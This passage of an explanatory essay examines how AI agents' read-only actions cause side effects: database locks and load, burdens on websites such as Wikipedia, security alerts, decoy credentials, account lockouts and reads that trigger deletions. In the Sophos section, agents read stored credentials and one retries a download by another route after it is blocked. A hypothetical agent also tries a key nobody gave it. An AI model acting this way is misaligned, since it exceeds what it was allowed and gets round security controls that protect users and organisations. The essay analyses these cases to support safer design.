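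A short read can cause the same trouble. PostgreSQL holds the lock until the end of the transaction, the group of operations the query belongs to, and a badly written tool may leave the transaction open after the query has finished. The agent may then spend minutes waiting for a model to respond or for its user to approve the next step. *From LLM Inference to Agentic Workloads* covers 35,037 coding-agent sessions from one day. The median session was active for only 20% of its lifetime. Most pauses lasted between one and ten minutes, though some lasted overnight. The study did not look at database locks, but these pauses suggest how long a forgotten transaction could stay open.

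Long reads can also slow a database down after they finish. PostgreSQL keeps old versions of changed rows for as long as a running query might need them, so outdated rows accumulate during a long read and later queries have to skip them. Databases also keep recently used data in memory for quick access, and an agent that reads through years of old records can push out the data that everyone else was using. PostgreSQL confines large scans to a small part of its own memory for this reason, but not every database does. On BigQuery, all the queries in a project normally share about 2,000 units of computing capacity, so one agent's large query can slow a colleague's dashboard without locking anything.

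An agent's extra reads may be harmless on a lightly loaded service but very disruptive to other users when the service is already close to its limit. *From LLM Inference to Agentic Workloads* reports a controlled test on an embedding service, which turns text into lists of numbers so that a program can search by meaning. A short request took 5.6 milliseconds when the service was otherwise idle, 40 milliseconds when long documents were arriving at 106,000 tokens a second, and 200 milliseconds when they were arriving at 128,000. Between the last two measurements, the background load grew by about a fifth and the delay grew fivefold, because short requests were stuck in the queue behind long ones.

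### How many queries agents send

*Supporting Our AI Overlords* (Liu, Ponnapalli and colleagues, University of California, Berkeley, 2025) argues that agents will become the main users of databases and that today's databases suit them badly. Its evidence comes from two small studies. In the first, two modest models answered questions from BIRD, a benchmark that tests how well models turn questions into database queries. Allowing more attempts raised the success rate by 14% to 70%. When the researchers broke 50 attempts at each question into their component operations, often less than 10–20% of the operations were distinct, so the database was mostly repeating the same work.

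In the second study, OpenAI's o3 model worked on 22 tasks that each required combining data from two databases. It sent an average of 12.67 queries per run, but only 1.26 of them attempted the whole task. It used the rest to check which tables existed, sample columns or try out part of an answer. When the researchers added a hint from a human expert, such as which column held the relevant information, the average fell to 10.38 queries. So the agent was using some of its queries to find information that a line of documentation could have provided.

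These 2025 models were doing fairly simple tasks. Tomitsuka and colleagues report that in the delivery-company benchmark, Claude Opus 5.5 ran 60 database queries in a fraud investigation and 86 in a counting task. Those two tasks were much harder, so the comparison does not show that newer models query more for the same question.

More queries don't always produce better answers, either. Muse Spark 1.3 read more data than any other model in that benchmark, and 57% of its data charges went on tasks where it scored less than 5 out of 100. *Both Ends Count! Just How Good are LLM Agents at "Text-to-Big SQL"?* (2026) describes an agent for large databases that was designed to avoid open-ended querying, because unrestricted loops can run up high bills without making the query more accurate. The agent inspects the tables, writes a query, has it checked and runs it, then returns the result or the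 error to the user, who has to deal with any errors.

The kind of query matters as well as the number. According to *Supporting Dynamic Agentic Workloads* (2025), database software is good at handling long analytical queries and frequent small transactions. An exploring agent instead sends a burst of tiny queries that each touch a new table or column, which makes it hard for the database to predict the next query or reuse earlier work. This is consistent with the Berkeley finding that agents repeat themselves, because that finding compared separate attempts at the same question. A single agent keeps moving on to new tables, and the next agent with the same question goes through those tables again.

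Agents in commercial use also repeat one another's reads. *From LLM Inference to Agentic Workloads* examines a question-answering agent that made 373,678 web searches in a day over 141,376 sessions. Of those searches, 67.3% used queries that occurred more than once. A second agent, an office assistant, made 64% of its page fetches to addresses that it fetched more than once. Saving results for ten minutes removed about a third of the redundant searches, but only 12% of the redundant fetches. Saving them for longer would remove more of the repeats but give agents older information.

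An agent that makes few searches on average can still have very long runs, and an operator who planned capacity around the average would not be ready for them. *A Picture of Agentic Search* (Pezzuti, Frieder and colleagues, 2026) reports the searches that small open models made on about 96,000 open-ended questions. A model with 7 billion parameters made roughly three searches per question. A 3-billion-parameter model from the same family searched about once in twenty questions, but one of its runs went to 186 rounds.

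### The load on other people's websites

When an agent reads a public website, the site's owner pays for the servers. Most complaints about AI traffic concern crawlers, programs that copy pages in bulk to train models. An agent fetches pages at a user's request. It may read far fewer pages than a crawler, but it comes back whenever someone asks again.

*Agents Surf the AI-Written Web* summarises a report by Human Security, a company that sells protection against bots. In 2025, training crawlers made up 68% of the AI-driven traffic that the company saw, scrapers that collect data for immediate use made up 32%, and agents that operate websites through a browser, as a person would, made up 1.7%. (The published shares add up to slightly more than 100%.) Over the year, traffic from training crawlers more than doubled and traffic from scrapers grew sevenfold. An agent that looks something up for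 a user may well be counted as a scraper, so 1.7% probably understates agents' share.

The best-documented case of the burden on a website is the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia. Its bandwidth use has risen 50% since January 2024, and its slides attribute the rise largely to bots. Engadget's *Wikipedia is struggling with voracious AI bot crawlers* explains why a bot's visit can cost more than a person's. People tend to read the same popular pages, which Wikimedia copies to data centres near them. Crawlers also read obscure pages, which have to come from a core data centre at greater expense. Bots accounted for 65% of the Foundation's most expensive traffic in 2025.

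An agent may or may not get a nearby copy of a page, depending on what the user asks for. If the user asks about yesterday's election, the agent will probably get one, like everybody else. If the user wants a history of minor railway stations in Moldova, the agent may read a hundred pages that nobody has opened for months, which are less likely to have nearby copies.

By March 2026 the Wikimedia Foundation was blocking or slowing about 25% of all automated requests, up to billions a day, according to its *Quo Vadis, Crawlers?* (2026). That month it also began limiting requests to its APIs because, according to Tweed's *New global API rate limits* (2026), the load on its infrastructure was unsustainable. Programs that identify themselves better get higher limits, so an agent that doesn't say who operates it will reach its limit sooner.

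In October 2026 the Foundation complained about agents directly. InternetUA's *Wikimedia звинуватила AI-агентів OpenAI у мільйонах запитів до своїх платформ* (2026) reports that the Foundation had found agents it links to OpenAI making millions of requests, crawling millions of pages and sending hundreds of thousands of queries to the Wikidata Query Service, which answers questions from Wikimedia's database of facts. The Foundation suspects that this traffic contributed to a partial outage of the service in May. Both the link to OpenAI and the role in the outage are the Foundation's own conclusions. If the Foundation is right, these agents did what people usually blame on crawlers, and the operator of a server that receives a million page requests cannot tell which of the two sent them.

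Counts of this traffic are also uncertain, because traffic classed as human may include undetected bots. According to heise online's report *Wikipedia*, the Foundation rechecked its 2025 figures and found that many apparent readers in May and June had been bots built to look like people.

### Searches per booking

In the travel industry, the look-to-book ratio is the number of searches a seller receives for each booking. At a ratio of 500, the income from one booking has to pay for 500 searches.

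Flight searches take a lot of computation to answer. The seller's system has to combine flights into routes, apply the rules of each fare and check whether seats are still available at that price. It can reuse recent answers, but prices change quickly, so a saved answer may include a fare that no longer exists. For this reason, some suppliers of flight data set a limit in their contracts on the ratio of searches to bookings and charge for searches above it.

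Agents can push up the ratio of searches to bookings because they can keep searching long after a person would get bored and stop. Suppose a user wants a cheap holiday and will leave from either of two airports, for any of three cities, on any of 30 days. Checking every combination takes 2 × 3 × 30 = 180 searches. To catch a price drop, the agent repeats them every six hours for two weeks. It runs 10,080 searches over 56 rounds, then books one ticket. If the travel site's contract allows 1,500 searches per booking and charges half a cent for each extra search, the site owes its supplier $42.90, which may be more than it earned on the ticket. If the user sees the fare and books directly with the airline, the site pays for the searches and earns nothing.

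## Reads that create records, raise alarms or lock accounts

Many services record who made each read, and security software searches those records for signs of a break-in. An agent that is only looking for a file can therefore raise an alarm or lock its owner out of her account.

### From log entry to alert

Suppose an agent asks a company's cloud service for a list of databases. The service records the request in its audit log, along with the network address it came from. Usually nothing else happens, and nobody looks at the entry.

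A log entry starts to have consequences when it matches a detection rule. *The Exclusion Ratchet* (Dhananjeyan and Kumaran, 2026) describes such a rule as a standing query that security software runs against every new log record. A match can add an alert to a queue for a security analyst to check. Some rules also block the action, while others only record the match, without raising an alert, so that the software can group it with later ones.

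A rule can look for a fixed pattern or a departure from someone's usual behaviour. Amazon's threat detection service, GuardDuty, detects such departures with a statistical model that considers who made a request, from where, and for which operation. According to AWS's *GuardDuty IAM finding types*, unusual "get", "describe" and "list" operations produce a finding called Discovery, which has low severity by default. Unusual reads of stored passwords and other secrets count as Credential Access, which has medium severity.

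A few reads can be enough to raise an alarm. An example on AWS's security blog shows a Discovery finding triggered by three operations: listing database tables, describing tables and describing database snapshots. The user did not normally make these requests, and they came from a network that was unusual for everyone in the account. An agent that runs on its provider's servers could meet both conditions on its first day, since it may explore parts of the account that its user never visits, from an unfamiliar network.

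### Why exploring resembles an intrusion

Intruders who have just entered a computer system rarely know what it contains, so they look around first. MITRE, a research organisation that maintains a widely used catalogue of attackers' methods, calls this stage Discovery. It covers techniques that help intruders "observe the environment and orient themselves before deciding how to act". This description could also apply to an agent's observation actions.

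The techniques in the catalogue include listing files, user accounts, shared drives, installed software and running processes, often with tools that come with the operating system. Agents do all of these things with the same tools. The catalogue also includes reading system logs, so an agent that checks the logs to see what its earlier reads triggered may look more suspicious.

The resemblance comes from not knowing the surroundings. A longtime employee knows where the contracts folder is and opens it directly. An agent that starts each conversation without memory of the last one has to list the drive, search for "contract" and open several files to find the right one, and it may do this again the next day.

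In *FP* (short for "false positive", an alert about something harmless), a post on the forum of the security company Rapid7, a user reports that the coding agent Claude Code repeatedly set off a high-priority rule by checking which versions of Python a computer had. The agent had used a wildcard to look up all commands whose names begin with "python", and the rule treated the wildcard as an attempt to disguise a command's name. The agent had only been reading, apart from recording its current folder in a temporary file.

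More careful rules would not remove all such alerts. In *Detecting Shadow AI*, Canale and Soulis (2026) built "behavioural twins" of agents. A twin is the same program as the agent, with the same pattern of connections, but it talks to an ordinary web service instead of a language model. Two simple rules, which looked only at which programs were running and whether they had network connections, flagged every twin. The test was small, with synthetic agents on one workstation, and Canale and Soulis acknowledge that a richer analysis of behaviour might do better. They also point out that a company mainly needs to know whether anyone authorised the agent, which cannot be determined from its behaviour.

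Other detectors flag an even wider range of agent activity. *Self-State Attacks on Self-Hosted AI Agents* (2026) reports that one standard detector flagged 58 of 60 ordinary agent runs in tests.

### A week of alarms at Sophos

*When AI agents look like attackers* analyses one week of data from June 2026 that Sophos' security software collected on customers' Windows machines. The agents included Claude Code, Cursor and OpenAI's Codex. Sophos counted unique machines, so a machine counts once even if an agent set off the same rule on it a hundred times.

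Among the rules that block an action, credential access accounted for 56.2% of hits and execution (running suspicious programs or commands) for 28.8%. The third-largest category, at 4.1%, was agents trying to run little-known programs. Among the silent rules, evasion accounted for 38.5% of hits, command and control (the traffic through which an attacker steers a machine) for 34.0%, and execution for 11.1%. Sophos attributes the evasion and command-and-control hits to the way agents make network calls, start other programs and write their commands.

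Only some of the activity that Sophos describes was reading.

| What the agent did | Agent | Kind of action |
|---|---|---|
| Decrypted the browser's saved data in order to automate a browsing session | Claude Code with GStack, an add-on | Read |
| Listed the credentials stored in Windows | Claude Code | Read |
| Shut down the browser, then ran a script that opened its stored credentials | Claude Code | Read, after an interruption |
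| Tried to download a Python installer with one Windows utility and, when Sophos blocked it, with another | Codex | Download |
| Tried to place a script in the folder of programs that run at startup | Cursor | Write |

The first action in the table triggered the most common kind of credential alert, which fires when a program decrypts browser credentials and made up 42.6% of the blocking hits in that category. Sophos considers the GStack case almost certainly harmless but thinks the rule should have fired, because a thief would do the same thing. It expects to adjust some rules for known agents and leave others unchanged.

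Simple listing accounts for a small part of these results. Sophos gives no figure for discovery, but its ranking implies that discovery made up less than 4.1% of blocking hits and no more than about 10% of silent ones. On these machines, agents triggered detections far more often by reading secrets than by looking through folders. Cloud services may differ, since GuardDuty has a category for unusual listing.

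The study cannot show how often agents raise alarms, because Sophos doesn't report the number of machines or how many had an agent that set off nothing. The Hacker News, a security news site, also cautions that the data cover only one vendor's customers. Sophos calls the work a first pass but writes that the trend is clear, which a single week of data cannot establish. Sophos also sells detection, so it has an interest in concluding that its detection works as designed. The individual examples are more persuasive than the percentages, because Sophos shows the commands the agents ran.

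Elastic, which sells security software, has a rule written for AI tools called *GenAI Process Accessing Sensitive Files*. It raises a high-severity alert when one of these tools opens, creates or changes files such as browser password databases and cloud credentials. Elastic acknowledges that agents may occasionally open credential files while analysing code, but it still recommends reviewing and revoking any key the tool may have exposed, so a single read could lead a company to replace its keys.

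### Decoy credentials

Security teams leave decoy credentials, which are fake passwords or keys, where an intruder might look. No legitimate program needs them, so the team can treat any use of one as a sign of trouble. Grafana Labs, which makes monitoring software, recommends putting them in places such as code repositories, configuration folders and shared drives. Coding agents routinely look in all of these places.

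Decoys differ in what triggers them. *Somebody Is Hunting For Your AI API Keys* (hrbrmstr, 2026) describes fake Amazon keys in settings files that raise an alert when someone tries to use them, but not when someone only reads the file. *Agentic Cloud Decoys* (2026) describes a fake storage bucket that records any suspicious interaction. The record triggers an investigation by another agent, which runs its own queries about the activity and permissions of whoever touched the bucket.

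Thinkst's *One for all the models out there!* (2026) introduces a decoy aimed at agents, a configuration file that points to a fake MCP server whose tools appear to offer credentials for other services. Whoever sets it up can choose to receive an alert when an agent connects to the server or only when it calls a tool. With the first setting, an agent raises the alarm just by finding out which tools exist. Thinkst, which sells decoys, recommends the second setting to companies that already use MCP.

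Suppose a developer asks an agent why her program can no longer upload files. The agent finds two sets of keys in the project folder. The first set doesn't work, so the agent tries the second to see whether the keys are the problem. This is an observation action, and a sensible one if the second set is real. But if the second set is a decoy, using it sends the security team an alert that they have good reason to believe. Grafana Labs' procedure for such an alert includes isolating the affected equipment, so the developer may lose the use of her computer while the team investigates.

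The side effect here is hidden on purpose. Better tool descriptions can't help, because a key labeled as a decoy would be useless. The agent's mistake was to try a key that nobody had given it for this task, which would have been a mistake even if the key were real.

Security teams trust decoys because ordinary users have no reason to touch them. *Honeypots for AI Agents* notes that this assumption fails on a computer that several developers share, where someone may come across a decoy by accident. Agents weaken the assumption further because, when told to "look through the project", they may open every file in it, including decoys, rather than just the files a person would need.

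### Account lockout

Ping Identity's *Account lockout* describes lockout as a way to slow down anyone who is guessing passwords. The mechanism counts failed logins whatever their cause, so an agent's attempts with an outdated password count the same as an attacker's guesses.

The limits vary by service. At the software company Alloy, seven consecutive failures lock an account for 30 minutes, and six more lock it for another 30. After 18 failures in total, the account stays locked until an administrator intervenes.

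Suppose an accountant's employer uses the same limits. She changes her password, but her agent's settings still contain the old one. She then asks the agent to find a supplier's contract, which could be on any of 12 file servers that all check passwords against one central directory. The agent tries the servers in turn. The seventh failure locks her account, so the remaining five servers refuse the agent too. The agent receives 12 refusals that look like separate problems, but they all began with the old password, and its repeated attempts made the problem worse.

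Meanwhile, the accountant tries to read her email with the new password. If the directory works like the service of Fluent Commerce, an order-management software company, she gets the same error message as for a wrong password. She may well think she mistyped it or the change failed. If the agent tries again at ten and at eleven, and she hasn't managed to log in in between, it adds six failures at ten and five at eleven. The total reaches 18 soon after eleven, and only an administrator can let her back in.

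Programs much simpler than language-model agents have caused this problem for years. According to Quest, which sells software for monitoring databases and servers, it can happen when a company changes the password of an account that its monitoring programs share. Programs that still have the old password keep trying it and quickly lock out all the others, which can number in the hundreds or thousands. Some of Quest's monitoring software now stops using an account after failed logins, before the server locks it.

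Repeated lockouts can raise an alarm. The security company Palo Alto Networks has an alert for accounts that lock excessively, which it classifies as brute force (systematic password guessing). It advises investigators to check, among other things, whether a program has stored outdated credentials. An alarm raised by an agent's read can also lead to a lockout if the security team responds by changing a password. Every program that still has the old password can then start failing, and those failures may lock the account.

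A failed login is an unusual observation action because it returns almost no information. The agent learned from the first server that its password did not work. Its next six attempts revealed nothing new about the password and used up the rest of the failed logins its owner was allowed.

### One real alert among 331

False alarms also make real ones harder to notice. Suppose a company's software logs 300,000 harmless events a month and wrongly flags one in 10,000 of them, producing 30 false alerts. If a real intrusion triggers one more alert, an analyst has to find it among 31.

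The company then gives its staff agents, which add 3 million harmless events a month. The rules are exactly as accurate as before, but they now produce 300 additional false alerts:

before: 1 ÷ (1 + 30) = 1 in 31, or about 3.2%

after: 1 ÷ (1 + 330) = 1 in 331, or about 0.3%

The example gives a low estimate of the alarms that agents raise, because it assumes that the rules flag their events no more often than anyone else's. The effect is an instance of the base-rate fallacy. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026) explains that even a very accurate detector produces mostly false alarms when real attacks are rare.

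*Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (2022) cites a working rate of 12 alerts an hour. At that rate, the 300 extra alerts take 25 hours, and the analyst's monthly total rises from about two and a half hours to more than 27. If she has only ten hours a month for this work, she can check 120 alerts. If she picks them at random, her chance of reaching the real one falls from 100% to 36%.

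She might not have to choose at random. If the agents' alerts all look alike and she can dismiss each in 30 seconds, dismissing all 300 takes two and a half hours and the harm is modest. But she may also dismiss a real intrusion that looks like an agent.

Layman and Roden (2023), in *A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate*, tested how false alarms affect people by asking participants to sort simulated alerts into true and false. *Cry Wolf* (2020) reports that 51 people judged 50 alerts each, and that 50% of the alerts were false for one group and 86% for the other. The group with more false alarms was 40% slower and its precision (the share of the alerts it called real that were real) was 47% lower, but it did not detect a significantly smaller share of the real attacks. Its precision was lower partly because it had 43 false alarms to misjudge, while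 the other group had 25. About one alert in seven was real even for the group with more false alarms, so the experiment is weak evidence about an analyst for whom only one in 331 is real.

At many security teams, the share of alerts that concern real attacks is already much smaller than at the company in the example. Dhananjeyan and Kumaran cite measurements from one security centre that received between 24,000 and 134,000 alerts a day, of which 0.01% concerned real attacks. Another 49% correctly matched activity that turned out to have a legitimate business reason. Most alerts about agents would belong in this second group, because the agent did open the credential file, but for work its user wanted done.

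### Who pays for a false alarm

Analysts respond to a noisy rule by adding an exclusion, a condition under which the rule does not fire. The Rapid7 user's team did this for Claude Code. Each exclusion saves time but makes the rule detect a little less. Dhananjeyan and Kumaran studied nine years of changes to SigmaHQ, a large public collection of detection rules, and found that its maintainers added exclusions 5.4 times as often as they withdrew them. They estimate that 86.7% of exclusions are still in force after three years. The study did not single out exclusions made for agents. If those last as long, a company could keep detecting less for years after it stops using the agent that made the noise.

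The log often contains the user's name instead of the agent's, which makes things difficult for her. Elastic instructs investigators to look at the user account behind the AI tool and decide whether the activity is normal for that person. Canale and Soulis's detector shows a notice that the user has to acknowledge, and they warn that a false positive interrupts someone who did nothing wrong.

Suspicion can also arise much later. Suppose an employee asks an agent to find out who approves travel expenses. The agent searches a shared drive and opens 40 files, two of which list colleagues' salaries. It finds the answer in another file and never mentions the salaries. Three months later someone leaks them, and investigators list everyone who opened those two files, including the employee. She has never seen the salaries and may not remember asking about travel expenses. If the agent's conversation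 history is gone, she has no way to show what happened.

Investigators also have a harder job, because they must work out which reads under her name were hers, which were the agent's, and whether any came from an intruder using her account. Elastic describes an investigation of a Mac on which a developer used coding agents, where much of the earlier activity was noise and the important events were mixed in with it.

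### Whether a log entry is a harm

A log entry is a side effect, but it is less clear whether it does harm. Most entries take up a tiny amount of storage and affect nobody. The argument for counting them as harmful is that they take up people's attention. A rule may flag any entry, an analyst may then have to check it, and someone reconstructing an incident has to read past thousands of them. The person named in an entry may also have to answer for it.

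But the log is often the only reliable account of what an agent did. The agent's summary may leave things out, as it left out the salary files. If the company later discovers that those files were confidential, only the log can show that the agent opened two of them and not all 200 in the folder. Canale and Soulis argue that a company can't govern agents it can't see. A company that switched off logs to spare its analysts would lose this evidence and might raise a new alarm, because AWS treats disabling logs as a possible sign of an attack.

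The second argument is stronger when applied to the log entry itself, because most of the harm in these examples came from what people could not tell from the entry. If the log had named the agent as well as the employee, for instance by giving the agent its own identity, the investigators could have asked what the agent was doing in the salary files. But accountability also depends on someone being able to read the log. If an agent opens five files to answer a question, its user can check the list in a minute, but nobody is likely to check a list of 5,000, even if it is just as complete.

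## Reads that trigger other actions

A read can trigger a much larger action, such as deleting an account or moving a machine. The best-known cases involve web links with commands in their addresses.

### Google Web Accelerator

In May 2005, Google released a test version of Web Accelerator, a program that made web pages seem to load faster by fetching linked pages before the user clicked the links. In the same week, the software company 37signals launched Backpack, an online organiser. Its users soon reported that their Backpack pages were "disappearing". *Google Web Accelerator* (2005), a post on the company's blog, Signal v. Noise, explains why.

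A Backpack page had a "delete" link whose address contained the command to delete. When a person clicked such a link, JavaScript (code that runs in the browser) could first ask "Are you sure?" The accelerator copied the address from the page and requested it directly, without clicking the link, so the question never appeared. The server received what looked like an ordinary request from a signed-in user and deleted the page.

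Search engine crawlers had followed links for years without doing this damage, because they could not log in. In the comments on the post, David Heinemeier Hansson of 37signals wrote that pages behind a login used to be safe from crawlers, and many developers had relied on that. The accelerator ran on the user's computer and had access to the same pages she did. An agent that works in its user's browser has the same access.

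Google had tried to avoid such links. Hicks (2005), in *Googles Accelerator Breaks Web Apps, Security*, quotes Marissa Mayer, then a director at Google, who explained that the program skipped addresses containing a question mark because a link that deletes something would typically have one. She conceded that this assumption might be wrong. Under this rule, the program would skip "page?do=delete" but could fetch "page/12/delete".

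It is unclear which links the accelerator fetched. According to the 37signals post, it fetched every link on the page, but commenters who tested it got conflicting results. One developer saw in his server's log that it fetched only links he had specially marked for it. Another opened administration pages full of delete links and lost nothing. Two more found that it fetched links their mouse had passed over, which could explain the conflicting results. One commenter suspected instead that Google had shown people saved copies of other users' pages and that they had clicked "delete" there. Google confirmed that it had shown people other users' pages on as many as five sites, but Mayer said that those viewers lacked the session cookies (the data by which a site recognises a signed-in user) needed to act as the other person. Prefetching remains the better explanation, especially since a programmer,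 Mike Rumble, told Hicks that he kept being signed out of his email, apparently because the accelerator was fetching the sign-out link.

People also argued about whose fault it was. The web standard of the time, which was less strict than the current one, said that a GET request "SHOULD NOT" do anything except retrieve. Willison (2005) pointed out in *Fighting RFCs with RFCs* that in internet standards this phrase allows exceptions for valid reasons, and Hansson thought a login was a good enough reason. Jason Fried, the president of 37signals, admitted that deletions should technically use buttons, which can send a different kind of request. But an agent looking at a page can't rely on that difference because, as Brocklehurst notes, designers can make buttons and links look like each other.

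GET requests that delete nothing can still cause trouble. One commenter's system locked a record whenever someone opened it for editing, so that two people could not change it at once. A program that opened every record in advance would have locked everyone else out.

37signals blocked the accelerator within 30 minutes of finding the cause. The program labelled its advance requests as "prefetch", so the server could refuse them. When a new version appeared later that year, Bicking, in *Google at it again*, complained that it had made the problems worse. In October, inforequest (2005), in *Google Web Accelerator*, replied to a WordPress mailing-list exchange in which one developer feared that the program might delete users and another called such fears unfounded. Google stopped developing the accelerator in early 2008, according to Labnol's *Google Chrome Gets a Web Accelerator*.

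Browsers still fetch some pages in advance, but more selectively. dri.es' *Speculation Rules changed my mind about prefetching* explains that browsers don't prefetch arbitrary links, since fetching a "/logout" link would sign the visitor out. Site owners can tell the browser which links it may load early. An example in Chrome for Developers' *Prerender pages in Chrome for instant page navigations* excludes administration pages and links that add something to a shopping cart. An agent visiting an unfamiliar website usually has no instructions about which links are safe to open.

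### One-click unsubscribe

Mailing lists had a similar problem. Senders can put an unsubscribe address in a message's header, and anti-spam software often fetches every address it finds there. If a single fetch is enough to unsubscribe, the software removes people from lists they wanted to stay on. According to the internet standard RFC 8058, *Signaling One-Click Functionality for List Email Headers* (Levine and Herkula, 2017), the sender can't tell whether a person or a program made the request.

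Senders first dealt with this by adding a confirmation page with a button. The anti-spam software fetched the page but didn't press the button, so only people who pressed it were unsubscribed. But people who find unsubscribing tedious may report the message as junk instead, which makes it harder for the sender to reach other inboxes. Mail providers also wanted to let people unsubscribe from within the providers' own programs, but their software would have had to interpret each sender's confirmation page.

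RFC 8058 solves this by using two kinds of request to the same address. The address contains enough information to identify the subscriber and the list, and a second header line indicates that the sender supports one-click unsubscribing. If a scanner fetches the address with GET, the server can return the confirmation page as before. If the user presses "unsubscribe" in her mail program, the program sends a POST request, the kind browsers use to submit forms, and the server removes her from the list immediately. The mail program must not send the POST without her consent, although the standard doesn't specify how to obtain it.

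The standard also forbids the server from redirecting the POST to another address, partly because many browsers have turned redirected POST requests into GET requests.

RFC 8058 covers only the unsubscribe address in the header. *I love RFC 8058 and you should, too* (Spam Resource, 2022) reports that security software still unsubscribes people by following links in the message body. Its author doubts that this happens in the millions, but he has seen companies get angry when their own chief executive was unsubscribed and stopped receiving the company's mail.

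A confirmation page may also give less protection against an agent than against a scanner. Levine and Herkula assume that only a live user would act on the page, but a language-model agent can read "Press here to confirm" and press it, particularly if its user has asked it to deal with anything that needs confirming.

An agent that opens every link also takes a much larger risk than a person who opens a few. If one link in a thousand carries out a command when fetched, someone who opens five links has about a 0.5% chance of triggering one. An agent that opens all 600 links in forty newsletters has a chance of

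1 − 0.999^600 ≈ 45%

Newsletters may be worse than this, since they usually have an unsubscribe link. The agent also doesn't control which addresses it encounters. Levine and Herkula note that spammers have long been able to make mail filters send GET requests to any website they choose by putting its address in a message. A filter can make these requests without being signed in to anything, which is also how RFC 8058 requires the unsubscribe POST to be sent. An agent that opens the same links in its user's browser may send the user's cookies with them, so a link in a stranger's email could act on the user's account at another site.

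### Network scans in factories

A ping sweep sends a short message to every address in part of a network and lists the addresses that reply. This is routine on an office network. *Penetration Testing of Industrial Control Systems* (Duggan, 2005), guidance from the US research centre Sandia National Laboratories, describes two sweeps on industrial networks that went badly.

One sweep was on a network that controlled nine-foot robotic arms. During the sweep, an arm whose controller had been in standby became active and swung round by 180 degrees. The person in the room happened to be out of reach. The other sweep, part of an inventory of the machines on a chip factory's network, caused a system that controlled chip production to hang. This destroyed $50,000 worth of wafers, the silicon discs from which chips are cut.

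Duggan also describes a gas utility that hired consultants to test the security of its office network. The consultants strayed into a part of the network connected to the control system and locked up that system, and the utility could not send gas through its pipelines for four hours. A security test usually involves more than listing devices, so this case is weaker evidence that harmless-looking reads can cause damage.

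These accounts are short and name no company or date. *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (Stouffer, Pease and colleagues, 2023), published by the US standards agency NIST as SP 800-82, repeats all three, but it is not an independent source because it cites the Sandia report for them and uses almost the same words. Neither document explains what in the messages set off the arm. Duggan says that the sweep caused the failure at the chip factory. He says only that the arm moved while the sweep was running, though he clearly means that the sweep caused it.

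His general explanation of why such devices fail is easier to assess. Factories keep control equipment much longer than offices keep computers, so its processors are often generations out of date, and its networks are slow. A burst of messages that an office computer would handle easily can take up all of a controller's processing time, leaving none for the machine it controls. The software that handles network messages may also contain unnoticed mistakes. In normal use, a controller may receive only a few kinds of message from a few known machines. A scan sends other kinds, which may trigger code that no one has tested.

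Too many messages can be enough to stop a controller. In August 2006, operators at the Browns Ferry nuclear plant had to shut down a reactor by hand after controllers stopped responding and two water pumps failed. Stouffer and colleagues report in their guide that the controllers crashed in later tests when they met excessive network traffic. The plant had installed them in redundant pairs, but both controllers were on the same network. The guide does not attribute the failure to a scan.

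Someone can usually restart a hung office computer with little loss, but a machine in a chip factory may stop with wafers halfway through a process that cannot be paused. The program doing the sweep would not detect the stoppage. It would list the robot's controller as an address that replied, or omit it if the controller crashed before answering.

### Registers, Git and SELECT

Reads can also trigger actions inside a single computer. A hardware register is a small storage cell that programs read at a fixed address, much as they read memory. Some registers clear when a program reads them. The 16550, a serial port chip once common in PCs, has a status register with a bit that shows when a byte has arrived corrupted. Normally the chip sets this bit to 1, and the driver (the program that operates the chip) reads the register and discards the byte. Reading the register resets the bit to 0.

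If an agent trying to find out why the connection is unreliable reads the register just before the driver does, the agent gets the 1 and the chip resets the bit. The driver, the only program that would have corrected the error, then reads 0 and accepts the corrupted byte as good.

Clearing the bit as part of the read keeps the driver from erasing an error it hasn't seen. If clearing took a separate step, a second error could arrive between the read and the clear, and the driver would erase it too. When there is no error to report, reading the register does not change the error bit.

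The second example involves Git, which developers use to track versions of their files. The command "git status" lists the files that have changed, and a coding agent may run it dozens of times in a session. To work quickly, Git keeps a file called the index, which records each tracked file's size and when it last changed. If these still match, Git treats the file as unchanged and doesn't read it. If the time differs, Git reads the file and may find that someone saved it without editing it. In that case, Git writes the new time into the index so that the next command can skip the file.

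The command "git status" lists changed files, but it may also update Git's index, which it first locks to stop other programs from writing at the same time. If a developer tries to commit her work (save a new version) at that moment, her command may find the lock and fail. According to Git's manual, the update is optional and only saves later programs some work. If another command already holds the lock, "git status" skips the update and carries on. But other commands can't detect that a lock is only for an optional update, according to the note introducing a Git option that avoids the lock. The note was written with code editors in mind, since some of them regularly run "git status" in the background. Running "git --no-optional-locks status" gives the same list without updating the index.

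Meyer's rule about queries would permit "git status" to update the index, since the update doesn't change the results Git reports. But a repository's settings can also name a program that "git status" runs to find out which files have changed, so running the command in a stranger's repository may start a program the stranger chose.

The third example is SELECT, the command that retrieves data from most databases. A SELECT can call a function, and in the PostgreSQL database a function can change data. Suppose a company's billing program gets each new invoice number from a database counter by running "SELECT nextval('invoice_number')", and the last invoice was number 5017. An agent looking for the latest invoice number copies this command from the program's code. The database moves the counter to 5018 and returns 5018, which is the wrong answer because there is no invoice 5018. The billing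 program's next invoice is number 5019, and the company's accountant later has to explain the gap. PostgreSQL does not put the number back even if the agent cancels its transaction.

The function may not appear in the query if the agent reads from a view, which is a saved query that looks like a table. An agent could run "SELECT * FROM overdue_customers" without knowing that this view calls a function that records a payment reminder for each customer it returns.

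A read-only transaction in PostgreSQL would block both the new invoice number and the reminders. It would not block "SELECT pg_terminate_backend(...)", which disconnects another program from the database, because ending a connection does not write to a table. If the company's website uses the same database account as the agent, the agent may be allowed to disconnect the website.

### Request, system and state

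In each of these cases, a small difference determines whether the read does harm. The difference may be in the request, as when a GET to an unsubscribe address shows a page and a POST to the same address removes the subscriber. It may be in the system, since a ping sweep that ruins a batch of wafers can be harmless on an office network. It may also be in the system's state at the time. Reading the serial port's status register hides an error only if one is waiting, and "git status" interferes with a commit only if one is in progress.

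A list of harmless command names therefore isn't enough to determine whether a read is harmless, because the name is only part of the request and contains no information about the system or its state. A "SELECT" command can look up a customer's address or disconnect the website. Google's question-mark rule similarly relied on how a web address looked, and it seems to have failed because 37signals wrote its web addresses differently.

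Such lists are still useful. An agent that can run "git status" without asking interrupts its user less, and the usual harm is a failed commit that she can repeat, so it is reasonable to approve some read-only commands automatically. More detailed lists would do better because they could account for both the request and the system. For example, a list could allow "git status" only with the option that avoids the lock, or allow ping sweeps in the office but forbid them in the factory. But the person writing the list cannot know in advance whether a colleague will be committing when the agent runs a command.

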